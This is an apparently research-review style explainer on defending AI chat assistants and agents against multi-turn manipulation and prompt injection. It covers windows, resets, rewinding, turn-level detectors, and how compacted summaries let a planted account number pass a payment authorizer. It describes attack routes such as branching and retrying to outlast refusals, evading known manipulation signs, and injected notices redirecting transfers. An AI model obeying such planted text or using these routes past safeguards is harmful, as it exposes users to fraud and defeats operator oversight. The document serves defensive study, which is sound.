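The amount of history kept explains much of the apparent conflict between the effective-horizon results and Li and colleagues' STAR tests, which found lower compliance when the model received only part of the history. The STAR window tests kept one or two scenes, less than the 2.6 messages that an average five-turn conversation needed. STAR's other cut shortened every scene but dropped none, so it doesn't correspond to a sliding window.

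The two studies also measured different outcomes. Li and colleagues measured how far compliance fell, while Wei and colleagues tested whether any short replay could recover the original score. A window could lower the average score and still leave many conversations in which the manipulation worked. The opening also mattered unusually much in the STAR conversations, because it set up a professional role that made the later questions look legitimate. Without that role, the failure rate on Llama-3-8B fell by 17.8 percent. A window that drops the opening should reduce this kind of manipulation more than it reduces manipulation through a series of messages that each make sense alone.

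In the two-turn replays, the last message was usually enough. This fits the STAR test without any history, where most requests still seem to have ended in a safety failure. In both cases, much of the manipulation was in the wording of the latest message.

### The refusal that drops out

Wei and colleagues found that shortening the history can also help an attacker. They saw this on all six models in the table above, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

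A likely reason is that the dropped turns contained refusals that had been protecting the model. *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) suggests how large this protection might be. It tested six models in several languages, using five-turn conversations. The attacks succeeded 54.7 percent of the time overall, but only 6.64 percent of the time in the 29 percent of conversations where the model refused the first message. This implies a success rate of around 74 percent in the remaining conversations.

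The researchers attribute the gap to the refusal staying in the context until the end. But a model is most likely to refuse immediately when a request is plainly harmful, and it would be less likely to comply with such requests anyway. The comparison can't separate these two explanations. STAR provides better evidence that the refusal itself has an effect, because inserting refusals lowered compliance while the final question stayed the same.

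An operator could keep refusals from being dropped by pinning them along with the system prompt, which would use few tokens. Jordan's tests showed that whether this helps depends on the model.

### What a reset cannot reach

A full reset doesn't remove what the user has learned. The shop's customer remembers the $56 and the assistant's agreement about loyal customers, and she may also have the whole conversation on her screen. Some products also save notes about a user between conversations, and those notes can remain after a reset.

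The effective-horizon study is closer to a test of resets than of sliding windows. Each replay began with an empty history, as a conversation does after a reset, and then repeated the same messages. Over five turns, a user who had kept the messages would have needed to resend about half of them, or two to three messages, to get back to the same point.

Starting again can help even a user who has learned nothing, because models don't always give the same answer to the same message. When Jordan resent refused requests to six models, four times each and each time in a new conversation, some got a mix of refusals and other replies. Depending on the model, there were between 9 and 144 such requests, out of roughly 7,000 prompts that excluded the most harmful ones. For a request like that, each new conversation is another chance. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of success and the attempts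 were independent, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Real attempts are not independent. A user who learns from each one will do better, and a request that the model always refuses will fail however often the user repeats it.

Microsoft's daily limit therefore mattered more for restarts than its session limit. Each pair of limits in the Bing table allowed ten full-length sessions a day, so raising both gave users longer conversations but no more full-length sessions. Users could still restart more often by keeping sessions short. To limit restarts, an operator has to keep a count outside the conversation, tied to an account or device, but people can open new accounts.

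Resets work better when the user is not the source of the manipulation. If the 30 percent discount came from a sentence planted on a supplier's web page, an honest customer would have no reason to repeat that sentence. After a reset, the assistant would offer her the normal price unless it read the same page again.

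## Rewinding and selective removal: finding what to take out

Truncation and resets work even if nobody knows where the manipulation is. Rewinding requires someone, or some program, to name the turn to return to. Let m be the turn in which the manipulation began, and d the turn in which a detector raises the alarm. Rewinding then takes four steps:

1. Detect a problem at turn d.
2. Choose an earlier turn r.
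3. Discard everything after turn r, so that C(H) = (t₁, …, tᵣ).
4. Continue with the user's next message.

The last two steps are mechanical. The second step is difficult because the rewind removes all of the manipulation only if it returns to a turn r before the turn m where the manipulation began, and an alarm at turn d doesn't reveal m.

Suppose a user starts to manipulate a model in turn 3 and the detector fires in turn 8. The detection lag, d − m, is five turns. Going back one turn removes only turn 8, the message that triggered the detector. The preparation in turns 3 to 7 stays in the conversation, and the user can try a milder version of the removed message. Going back to the end of turn 2 would remove all the manipulation, and going back further would only discard harmless turns.

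When *SafeHarness* (2026), a security design for AI agents, confirms an attack, it restores the most recent checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the agent's surroundings and memory. This can easily go wrong, because it works only if the attack began after the checkpoint. If the harness saves a checkpoint after every turn, the agent goes back just one turn, as in the example.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) has a reviewing model look for a range of acceptable checkpoints instead. The latest is just before the agent committed to the failing course, because any later checkpoint would keep the mistake. The earliest is the point where rewinding further would only discard sound work. For a manipulated chat, the latest acceptable point matters most, because the first manipulative turn may have most of the effect, as it did in Li and colleagues' measurements.

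Even a correct rewind can leave the agent's effects outside the conversation in place. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) warns that an agent restored from a faithful checkpoint may continue from a combination of states and outside effects that never existed together. If the shop's assistant placed the order for the grinder in turn 10, rewinding to turn 3 wouldn't cancel the order, and the assistant would no longer know about it.

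### From an alarm to a starting point

Researchers usually build conversation-level detectors to stop harm, so they measure how long before the harm the alarm comes. *SafeDream* (2026) defines a detector's lead as the number of turns between the alarm and the model's compliance. If the model in the example would have complied in turn 10, the alarm in turn 8 has a lead of two turns. That is early enough to prevent the harm, but the operator still has six turns to remove.

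Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, describe a system that computes a risk score at every turn. It prompts a language model to rate the newest message from 1 to 5. Further prompts ask whether the conversation is escalating towards harm and whether the model's last reply might have helped it along. The score at turn i is

Fᵢ = Rᵢ + (1 − (Rᵢ − 1)/4) · √(αh² + βa²)

Here Rᵢ is the rating of the newest message, and α and β are fixed weights. The values h and a come from the previous turn's judgments of the history and the reply, and are zero if those judgments were favourable. The history counts fully when the newest message looks harmless (Rᵢ = 1) and not at all when it has the top rating. If the score hasn't fallen over three turns, the system adds a penalty. The system answers with restrictions if the score is above 2.0 and refuses if it is above 3.5. After one refusal, it refuses everything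 else in that conversation.

Ma and colleagues tested this on two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, against X-Teaming and another automated method. The attacks succeeded 73 to 100 percent of the time without the defence and 0.2 to 4.0 percent with it. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by 2.8 percentage points on both models, to 12.4 and 18.8 percent. Those prompts were single messages that resemble harmful ones, so this doesn't measure how often a long, innocent chat would trigger the permanent refusal. The checks took 15 to 22 seconds per turn on one consumer graphics card.

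In the X-Teaming conversations, the attacker writes every user message, so the manipulation starts in turn 1. THRD first refused in turn 1 in only 18.0 percent of cases on Qwen and 29.1 percent on Llama. Most first refusals came in turn 2. Rewinding one turn at the first refusal would therefore have left some of the attacker's text in the conversation in 71 to 82 percent of cases.

The stored scores could help an operator choose a better rewind point. In turn 1, about 86 percent of the attack conversations already scored between 2 and 4, before most of them had drawn a refusal. An operator could use the high threshold to raise the alarm and the low one to choose the rewind point, returning to just before the first turn that scored above 2.0. The low threshold would sometimes pick out a harmless turn, but it would apply only after an alarm, so the mistake would remove a few extra turns rather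 than block an innocent user. Ma and colleagues didn't test this, since their system refuses permanently instead of rewinding.

### Reasoning about what the user wants

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trains the chat model itself to look for manipulation. Before each reply, the model writes a short analysis in four parts. It lists any of 11 signs of manipulation that it finds, such as building rapport, gradual escalation or treating a request as routine. It then makes the best case for an innocent reading of the conversation and the best case for a hostile one, and scores how plausible each one is. From these it derives a risk score from 1 to 5, which determines whether it answers, answers cautiously or declines.

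On Llama-3.1-8B, this training reduced the average success rate of seven multi-turn attack methods from 74.9 percent to 14.5 percent. With the training, the rates for individual methods ranged from 1.7 to 21.7 percent. The trained model fully answered 93.3 percent of harmless prompts on sensitive topics, about as many as before. Repeating the training on Qwen3-8B gave almost the same average attack success rate, 13.8 percent. All the attacks were in English, and Miah and colleagues point out that someone who knows the 11 signs could design messages to avoid them.

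The written analysis is more useful for rewinding than a score alone because it gives a reason that an operator can check against the transcript. In the shop conversation, the customer's remark in turn 4 about her years of loyalty could count as building rapport, and "the loyalty price" in turn 7 as treating the discount as routine. But the model may not flag a sign until late in the conversation. It flagged at least one sign in 4 percent of first turns and 85 percent of seventh turns in the attack conversations, while the rate in harmless conversations stayed near zero throughout. The signs separate the two kinds of conversation well by the end, but an operator who rewound only to the first flagged turn would often keep some of the manipulation.

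### A guarantee about stopping in time

A developer can also add a statistical guarantee to an existing detector. In the method of Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, a program updates a safety score at each turn and ends the conversation when the score falls to a threshold λ. To set λ, the developer collects n malicious conversations and marks the last turn at which stopping each one would still prevent an unsafe reply. The developer then picks the least strict λ that stops at least (n + 1)γ of them in time. For a new malicious conversation of the same kind,

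P(stopped in time) ≥ γ

With γ = 0.95 and 60 conversations, λ has to work on 58 of them. With only 15 conversations, it would have to work on 15.2, which is impossible, so the rule ends every conversation at the start. The rule needs at least 19 example conversations to give a 95 percent guarantee without doing this.

The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues allowed their system to stop 5 percent of harmless conversations, it missed 3.4 to 12.5 percent of attacks in four sets of machine-generated conversations. In two sets that combined human-written attack prompts with real harmless chats, it missed 19.8 and 47.2 percent. The guarantee assumes that new attacks resemble the collected ones. In tests with unfamiliar attack strategies, it held in most cases but not all.

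Stopping a conversation in time is also easier than finding where the manipulation began. A system can meet the guarantee by ending a conversation in turn 8, just before an unsafe reply, even if the manipulation began in turn 3. A second version of Conf-Guard checks each message before the model replies and is meant to stop at the first malicious one, which should be closer to the start. At the same rate of false alarms, it missed 58.4 and 61.6 percent of attacks in the two sets with human-written prompts.

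### Whether the signal inside the model lasts

Other detectors use the model's internal numbers. GradSafe, which checks single prompts, pairs a prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient, the direction in which training would change the model to make that reply more likely. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients, so GradSafe scores a new prompt by how closely its gradient matches theirs.

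In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested this on 537 multi-turn attacks written by people. They scored groups of consecutive user messages and used the highest group score as the score for the whole conversation. Their main measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

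With groups of three messages, the AUC was 0.98 against machine-written harmless conversations but only 0.76 against real ones. An alarm threshold set on the machine-written conversations flagged 9 percent of them and 91 percent of the real ones.

Scoring each message alone worked best, with an AUC of 0.81, and adding more history made the result worse. Sheta and colleagues think that harmless messages dilute the signal, but that doesn't explain the result on Qwen2.5-7B, where the full history worked best, though with an AUC of only 0.59. More history also helped a detector of a different design in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), where using all the user's messages instead of only the current one cut false alarms from 51 to 22 percent and missed attacks from 6 to 4 percent.

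The gradient method does point to a specific message, the one with the highest score. But Sheta and colleagues' results suggest that the signal is strongest near the harmful goal, so that message is likely to be close to the end of the manipulation. In automated attacks that escalate gradually, the messages hardly stood out. On 149 successful attacks of this kind, the AUC was 0.50 for single messages, which is chance level, and 0.31 for groups of three, where the attacks usually scored lower than ordinary chats.

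| Detector | Attacks missed | False alarms | Harmless material in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| THRD | 0.2–4.0% | 12.4% and 18.8% | Single prompts |
| TRACE | 14.5% on average | 6.7% not fully answered | Single prompts |
| Conf-Guard, checking replies | 3.4–12.5% (generated attacks), 19.8% and 47.2% (human-written prompts) | 5%, fixed in advance | Whole conversations |
| GradSafe, one message at a time | 49% (human-written attacks) | 10%, fixed in advance | Whole real conversations |

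The rows come from different attacks and models, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. They suggest caution about low miss rates in tests that used no real harmless conversations. In all four studies, the attacker wrote the user's side from the first message, so none tested a chat that starts honestly and becomes manipulative in turn 3. The choice of rewind point matters most in that kind of chat.

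### Searching backwards after the alarm

A detector that runs during a chat has to assess turn 3 before turn 8 has happened. After an alarm, a program can search the whole transcript, including the outcome, for the source of the problem. Several research groups have built programs that do this, mostly to find unintentional mistakes.

*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of guarantee as Conf-Guard to locating an error. Given a failed run by a group of AI agents, the method returns an unbroken range of steps that contains the decisive error with a chosen probability. The agents then go back to the start of that range. If the range for a manipulated chat were turns 3 to 5, the operator would return to the end of turn 2. Demanding more certainty widens the range and so discards more of the conversation. The method assumes one decisive error,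 though Feng and colleagues acknowledge that small errors can add up to a large one, as often happens in gradual manipulation. To use the method on chats, an operator would first need example conversations marked with the turn where the manipulation began.

Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, look for several errors at once. Their program, Loci, treats a conversation as a series of updates that narrow down what the user wants. If a user asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant notes "before 6 p.m.", that update rules out the right flight. When the user rejects the assistant's proposal, Loci gives each earlier update i a score:

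cᵢ = Σₓ b(x) [1 − ℓᵢ(x)]

Here b(x) is the probability that the user wants x, given the rejection and the earlier updates, and ℓᵢ(x) is 1 if update i allowed x and 0 if it ruled x out. An update scores high if it ruled out things the user now seems likely to want. Loci removes an update with a high score, asks the user about one with a middling score, and otherwise leaves the record unchanged.

In a guessing game with deliberately inserted errors, Loci's first choice was a real error in 74.4 percent of failed games at the highest error rate, compared with 62.8 percent for the next best method. Those games contained 2.7 errors on average, so finding any one of them was easier than finding the earliest, which a rewind needs. Across all error rates, selective repair took about 10 further exchanges, compared with 64 for starting over. The advantage was much smaller in conversations about bookings,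 at 2.6 exchanges against 3.2, because the assistant could ask for a lost detail again.

Llama 3.1 8B was worse at finding its own errors than Loci, whose ranking cut the number of further exchanges by 41 percent. A shop should therefore be wary of relying on the assistant that agreed to the loyalty price to find where the conversation went wrong. Loci would need changes before it could help the shop, because it assumes that the user has a fixed, honest goal. It also settles doubtful cases by asking the user, and a customer who wants the discount would confirm the loyalty price.

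Other tools trace a reply back to the text that influenced it. *Tokengeist* (2026) scores each earlier turn by how strongly its most influential sentence affected the reply. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) does something similar with internal features averaged over each turn. In one real 14-turn conversation, a model went from refusing to complying to producing garbled output, and the method linked that output to material about nuclear weapons and domination in earlier turns. An operator could start from the reply that granted the discount and look for the earliest turn with a strong influence. But a strong influence isn't necessarily harmful, since the customer's first question about the grinder also shaped the sale.

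### What developers and users do after a refusal

In current practice, developers mostly don't search for the specific content to remove. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* covers cases in which a safety classifier stops one of Claude's replies. Refusals will continue until the developer removes or rephrases the turn that triggered the first one, or clears the whole history, as the sample code does.

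In the earlier example, removing or rephrasing the refused turn would leave the manipulation in turns 3 to 7. Clearing the history would remove it, along with the two harmless turns. The guide presents these options as ways to resume the conversation, and none of them involves finding where the problem began.

Anthropic now also recommends sending the refused request to another Claude model, because the same model will usually refuse it again. If the request still includes the whole conversation history, the second model reads the same manipulation and may resist it better or worse than the first.

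Users can choose a rewind point too. Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end chats in its consumer apps as a last resort against persistent abuse, mainly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. The user can't send new messages in an ended chat, but can immediately start another one, or edit an earlier message and continue in a new branch. Anthropic allows branching so that people don't lose long conversations that matter to them.

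This form of rewinding is useful to an honest user, but a manipulative user can branch from just before the message that failed and keep all the preparation. After a reset, that user must at least resend the messages needed, typically two or three in Wei and colleagues' replays.

Branching also makes it easy to try repeatedly, and small chances of success add up, as they do after resets. If each independent attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one of 20 attempts will succeed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. With 59 attempts, it passes 95 percent. A defence that looks strong in a test with one attempt per request may therefore do little against someone who can branch repeatedly.

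Although real attempts aren't fully independent, this calculation can come close to measured results. Miah and colleagues also ran repeated single-message attacks on their trained Llama model, which succeeded on 11.7 percent of requests within three attempts. That is about 4 percent per attempt, which would give 34 percent within ten, and the measured figure was 38.3 percent. For the untrained model, the same calculation gives 98 percent, but the measured figure was 90.8 percent, probably because some requests are much harder than others. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) cites research in which success also rises with each attempt but levels off, and concludes that persistence is the main thing to detect.

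An operator who rewinds should therefore keep a record that the conversation was suspicious, even after removing the turns that raised the suspicion. When Ma and colleagues let their system judge each new message afresh after a refusal, attack success on Llama-3-8B rose from 1.6 to 5.2 percent. Permanent refusal prevents this, but it also keeps legitimate users blocked after a false alarm. *SafeHarness* proposes a compromise in which each rollback also removes some of the agent's tools, starting with destructive ones, and the agent regains them through a series of safe actions. A shop could similarly rewind to turn 3 and require a person to approve any discount for the rest of the session.

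### Removing only the model's own replies

A different kind of cut keeps all the user's messages and removes the model's replies, so nobody has to find a starting turn. In the shop conversation, it would remove the assistant's agreement about loyal customers, the $56, and the assurance in turn 9. It would also remove the refusal in turn 3. It would keep the customer's instruction about her address, but also her own mentions of the loyalty price.

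In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied how such cuts affect ordinary conversations. They took real chats, had four models answer with different parts of the history, and asked GPT-5 to compare the answers. Replacing each earlier reply with a placeholder lowered quality modestly, but the answers stayed on topic about as well as before. Replacing each reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better answers than the full history. Removing the whole history, including the user's messages, made the answers substantially worse, although 36.4 percent of the later messages made sense on their own.

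Less history can help partly because it reduces context pollution, in which a model carries errors or habits from its earlier replies into new ones. In one chat, a user asked for code using one method of plotting data and later asked for a different method. The model copied over a setting that was wrong for the second method, but got the code right when the earlier reply was removed. A judging model found pollution in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3 percent), across 59 of 150 conversations. Most often, the model stuck to its earlier approach after the user had asked for something else.

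To test whether length alone caused the problem, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had the model answer again. The problem disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This makes length an unlikely cause, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because with the earlier replies gone the model had no old code or false claims to repeat.

Omitting the model's replies fails badly when they contain something it needs. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), a follow-up, tested this on simulated telephone support, where the model looks up a customer's settings and fixes a fault. With the full history, three models solved 68 to 79 percent of the cases. Without their own replies, which held the results of their lookups, they solved none and repeated the same lookups until they ran out of steps.

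The follow-up proposes a more careful procedure, in which a second model, the analyzer, first reads only the user's messages and writes down what the user wants. It then compares the assistant's replies with that description. If it finds a problem, the harness replaces the conversation with the description and whatever earlier work the analyzer judged correct. On a set of database questions that users revealed piece by piece, accuracy was 56.1 percent with the full history, 69.2 percent with the assistant's replies omitted and 75.7 percent with this procedure. On the support calls, the procedure scored 7 to 12 points below the full history.

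The analyzer was good at finding errors, but the procedure didn't remove them selectively. It removed 97.6 percent of the false statements that the researchers planted among the assistant's replies. But in a test on passages that the assistant had written itself, it kept only 5 of 66, and none of those that had helped the model answer correctly. The procedure improved accuracy by restarting from a clean description of the task, not by cutting out the bad parts.

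The analyzer also had to write that description without seeing the replies. When it could see them, accuracy fell from 80 to 40 percent on mathematics problems and from 53 to 11 percent on programming problems, below the level without any intervention. Telling it to use only the user's requirements didn't solve the problem. A program that searches a chat for the turn where manipulation began may be vulnerable in the same way, since it has to read the text that misled the first model.

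Both studies measure accuracy and answer quality, and neither tests resistance to manipulation. They also assume the user is reliable. In the shop conversation, an analyzer that relies only on the customer's messages could report that she wants the grinder at the loyalty price, and the assistant would start afresh with the manipulation as its task. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the content of a history mattered far more than its apparent author, which is another reason to doubt that removing one side's words would be enough.

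Selective removal suits prompt injection better. If the 30 percent discount came from the supplier's web page, the harness has recorded when that page entered the conversation, so once someone identifies the page as the source, the operator knows exactly where the problem started. The operator can then delete the page and every later reply or piece of reasoning that might have drawn on it, and keep the customer's own messages. If the customer repeated the offer in one of them, the operator has to deal with that message separately.

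## How manipulated content survives in a summary or saved memory

The operator can delete the supplier's web page while it is still a separate item in the history. Compaction merges whatever it keeps from the page with the customer's requests and the assistant's conclusions in a single summary, often without marking where each sentence came from.

An agent that can spend money or send files can mistake a stranger's text for permission to act once that text is in a summary or saved memory. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, traced how this happens in two widely used coding agents and a simulated bank.

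### One account number, followed through a compaction

In one of their tests, a user gives a banking assistant her landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. An attacker has written the notice, which states a different account. The attacker's number then passes through four steps:

1. The assistant reads the notice with a tool. The history labels the notice as a tool result, which keeps it apart from the user's messages.
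2. The conversation fills up, and the compactor summarizes it. It copies the notice's account number as a fact, next to the number the user gave.
3. The harness puts the summary into the conversation as a user message.
4. The user asks the assistant to pay this month's rent. The program that checks payments takes the summary for the user's own words and allows a transfer to the attacker's account.

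The program in step 4 is an authorizer. Fei and colleagues mainly tested one called Progent, which uses a language model to turn the user's request into a policy, a list of permitted tool calls with limits on details such as the recipient. Progent then blocks every call outside the policy. This protects against prompt injection as long as the text Progent treats as the request came from the user. Progent takes that text from a fixed position, where the latest user message should be.

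A compactor can also record planted text as unfinished work. In another case, the user asked only about her spending in March, and one transaction contained an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent refused the transfer because the question didn't call for one. The summary then listed the blocked transfer as an open task, and the next policy Progent derived permitted exactly one transfer, to the attacker. Neither program malfunctioned, since the compactor recorded what was outstanding and Progent enforced its policy.

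Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Every one put the summary into the conversation as a user message. Codex compacted so often because they set it to do so at 15,000 tokens, but this early trigger shouldn't affect where the summary goes, since that depends on the harness's code. The code of eight other harnesses, including Gemini CLI and LangChain, also inserts the summary as a user message, as does *RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents.

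Repeated compaction can reinforce the error. According to *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), the agent framework OpenClaw gives the previous summary to the compactor as a user message. If the first summary leaves out who made a claim, the second compactor therefore receives that claim in a message labeled as the user's.

*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the short introduction that Codex puts before the summary. The introduction identifies the summary as another language model's work, but a reader still can't tell where the summary's claims came from. Codex's compaction prompt calls for constraints and user preferences, but not for a record of who stated them.

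### Why the author matters more than the wording

To separate the effect of the text from that of its label, Fei and colleagues gave Progent different inputs after the same attacked banking sessions. In the next message, the user asked the assistant only to continue.

| What followed the compaction | Policy gained permissions | Policy named the attacker's account | Policy allowed the attacker's transfer |
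|---|---|---|---|
| The user's next message alone | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The user's earlier request, restated | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The summary as a user message | 21 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| The same summary as a tool result | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

All 28 summaries in the last row contained the attacker's account number, but none affected the policy. This is expected because Progent doesn't read tool results when it first derives a policy. A test of a different defence, spotlighting, is more informative because the same model read the summary in both versions. Spotlighting puts markers around tool results and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. The agent carried out the attacker's transfer in 34 of 64 episodes when the summary was a user message, and in 5 of 64 when it was a marked tool result.

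Bullwinkel and colleagues found that merging a conversation into one user message barely changed how two small models represented an answer. They measured whether the models represented the text as harmful. An authorizer, which decides what the agent may do, should treat the same account number differently depending on whether the user or a stranger supplied it. Rewording the text around the number changes little if the authorizer still attributes that text to the user.

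When a small model, GPT-4o mini, compacted the conversation, losing the record of who wrote what removed most of Progent's protection. After compaction, the attacks succeeded in 31 of 100 cases with Progent (26 in a repeat of those runs) and 33 of 100 without any defence.

Progent's developers derive one policy per session in their own integrations, so a later summary can't affect it. These tests instead derived a new policy for each request, which makes long sessions more useful but exposes the authorizer to the summary. The assistant completed 41 of 60 second tasks with a new policy for each request, compared with only 7 of 60 with a fixed policy.

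Summaries can create false permissions without any attacker. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave small open-weight models office and coding tasks and a separate ledger of what was permitted. On new tasks, 0.1 percent of the summaries by Qwen3-8B and 1.3 percent of those by gpt-oss-20b contained an approval that contradicted the ledger. These figures are minimums, because only summaries flagged by a simple program were read closely.

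Chu traced 42 such summaries. In 21 of them, the false approval came from a remark by someone who had no authority to approve anything, and in 18 it came from an approval that had since been withdrawn. The models had kept the approving words but left out the fact that made them invalid. When neutral filler replaced the false approvals, the number of runs with unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 out of 120, and from 17 to 11 out of 48 in a later set. With the full history, there were none in the first set and 4 in the second. The size of the effect is uncertain because Chu chose the pooled comparison after seeing some of the results, and only gpt-oss-20b contributed to the drop in the first set.

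A summary can also misattribute the assistant's own words. Fei and colleagues cite a Codex user who reported that a summary had presented the assistant's plan as something the user had authorized. In the shop conversation, the same error would present the assistant's arithmetic about a $56 grinder as a price the shop had approved.

### How much of the planted detail reaches the policy

Let s be the share of summaries that keep the attacker's account number, and c the share of those summaries whose policy then names it. The overall share of policies that name the account is

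s · c

If 80 percent of summaries keep the number and half of the policies based on those summaries name it, then 40 percent of all policies name it (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4). In a measured case, 26 of 40 banking summaries (65 percent) produced with Claude Code's default prompt kept the number, and 11 of those 26 (42 percent) led to a policy that named it. That is 11 of 40 overall, or about 28 percent.

The overall share can't exceed s unless the program that writes the policy somehow guesses a number it hasn't seen. Fei and colleagues' retention bound limits how likely such a guess is:

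P(policy names x) ≤ ℓ² · 2⁻ʰ

Here x is the account number, which the attacker chose independently of the program and its tools, and ℓ is the policy's maximum length in characters. The min-entropy h measures how hard x is to guess from the text the program reads. The best single guess is right with probability 2⁻ʰ. A policy of ℓ characters contains at most ℓ² different strings, and each equals x with probability at most 2⁻ʰ.

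The bound is negligible for a random 20-digit number and a policy of 5,000 characters, at 25 million divided by 10²⁰. It exceeds 1 for a random six-digit number, so it rules out nothing in that case. In the experiments, the attacker's identifier was missing from 918 of 1,472 summaries, and none of the policies that resulted from those summaries contained it.

Both s and c depend on the compaction prompt. Fei and colleagues tried 18 prompts from 11 products with the same small model. Across Claude Code's eight prompts, s ranged from 10 to 85 percent on banking tasks. Gemini CLI's prompt kept the account in 20 of 40 summaries, but those summaries tended to describe the transfer as blocked, and only 3 of the 20 policies named the account. OpenHands' prompt kept the account in 11 summaries, which listed the transfer as pending work, and 9 of those 11 policies named it. A prompt that keeps more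 of the planted text can therefore be safer if it also records what happened to that text.

A summary can also mark the account as suspicious, with a word such as "untrusted" or "scam". Policies named the account in 7 of 230 cases with such a mark and in 349 of 536 without one. Some of this difference may come from other features of the marked summaries. Inserting a single warning sentence and changing nothing else lowered the share of policies naming the account from 61 to 39 percent.

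Longer sessions don't reliably remove the detail. Under Claude Code's default prompt, adding up to 64 harmless tool calls before or after the planted text left s about the same or raised it. A sliding window, by contrast, would eventually drop an old document.

### Planted instructions and planted data

Newer compactors are good at marking planted instructions. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 kept the attacker's identifier in 220 summaries and marked it in 219 of them. But they rarely added a mark when the attacker's document only stated an account number, as in the rent example. The table shows the results of that test, in which the same two models wrote summaries under Claude Code's and Codex's prompts. GPT-4o derived the policies in the first run, and GPT-5.5 derived them in the second.

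| What the notice contained | Summaries that marked it | Summary-based policy allowed the attacker's account (GPT-4o) | Summary-based policy allowed it (GPT-5.5) | Policy from the user's own words allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction | 159 of 159 | 0 of 160 | 0 of 160 | 0 of 40 with either model |
| An account stated as data | 30 of 319 | 290 of 320 (91%) | 189 of 320 (59%) | 0 of 80 with either model |

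A better policy writer reduced the problem, but it remained in more than half of the cases even though the user had stated the right account. When GPT-5.4 mini then acted as the agent, it completed the transfer to the attacker in 33 of 80 episodes.

Compactors treat the two kinds of text differently because an ordinary notice has no reason to give orders to an AI model, while many genuine notices state account numbers. A planted order stands out, but a planted number looks like the real thing. Fei and colleagues express this as a theorem about text-only systems, meaning those that have only the text itself to show who wrote what:

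p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

P_L is the probability distribution of the texts the system reads when a legitimate source wrote the document, and P_A is the distribution when the attacker wrote it. The system allows an action using the document's account number with probability p_L in the first case and p_A in the second. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P_L and P_A give to the same event. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

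If genuine and forged notices are so alike that the total variation distance (TV) between them is 0.1, a system that accepts 90 percent of genuine account changes must also accept at least 80 percent of forged ones. If TV is 0, it accepts both equally often. Some text-only system reaches the bound, but building it would require knowing exactly how the two kinds of notice are distributed.

A better compaction prompt or a stronger model can't overcome this limit, because both still work only with text. A text-only authorizer can make both probabilities zero by refusing every account number that comes from a document, but then it also refuses genuine changes. To do better, it needs a record of who wrote the number. Before compaction, the labels in the history separate the user's messages from her documents, but that separation is lost when a summary of both is placed in a single user message.

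### Leaving the detail out, or keeping the user's words

The simplest fix is to tell the compactor to leave out identifiers such as account numbers. When Fei and colleagues tried this, s fell to zero, but the resulting policies still allowed the attacker's transfer in 41 percent of banking episodes, compared with 54 percent under a prompt that preserved identifiers. Many of these policies permitted a payment without restricting the recipient, and the agent could find the attacker's account number by rereading the planted document. Across the compaction prompts they tested, the agent completed the transfer in 26 of the 80 episodes in which the summary had dropped the number but the policy still allowed the payment.

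A second option is to label the summary as a tool result, so that the authorizer reads only the user's newest message. In the rent example, the user requests a payment in that message but doesn't name the recipient, because they gave the account before the compaction. The policy didn't restrict the recipient in any such session.

Their own solution, a "witnessed-request gate", gives the agent and the authorizer different texts:

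1. When a user message arrives, the harness attaches a code computed from the text, its place in the session and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can produce a valid code for a new or altered message.
2. At compaction, a trusted program copies all the user's messages word for word, in order, and adds a code for the complete list. The agent gets a summary as before.
3. Before Progent derives a policy, the gate checks the messages, their order and their number. If everything matches, Progent receives only those messages. Otherwise the policy is empty and permits nothing.

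This is pinning, with a check that nobody has tampered with the pinned text. Checking the order of the messages stops an attacker from replaying an old one, and checking how many there are stops an attacker from hiding a later one, such as a cancellation. Tampering can block the assistant but can't change what the user appears to have asked for.

The researchers ran the attacked sessions again after compaction, with 40 episodes in each condition:

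| What the authorizer read | What the agent read | Attacker's actions completed | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| User's newest message | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| All user messages, through the gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| All user messages, through the gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| All user messages, through the gate | User messages only | 1 | 26 |
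| Original request, without compaction | Full transcript | 2 | 27 |

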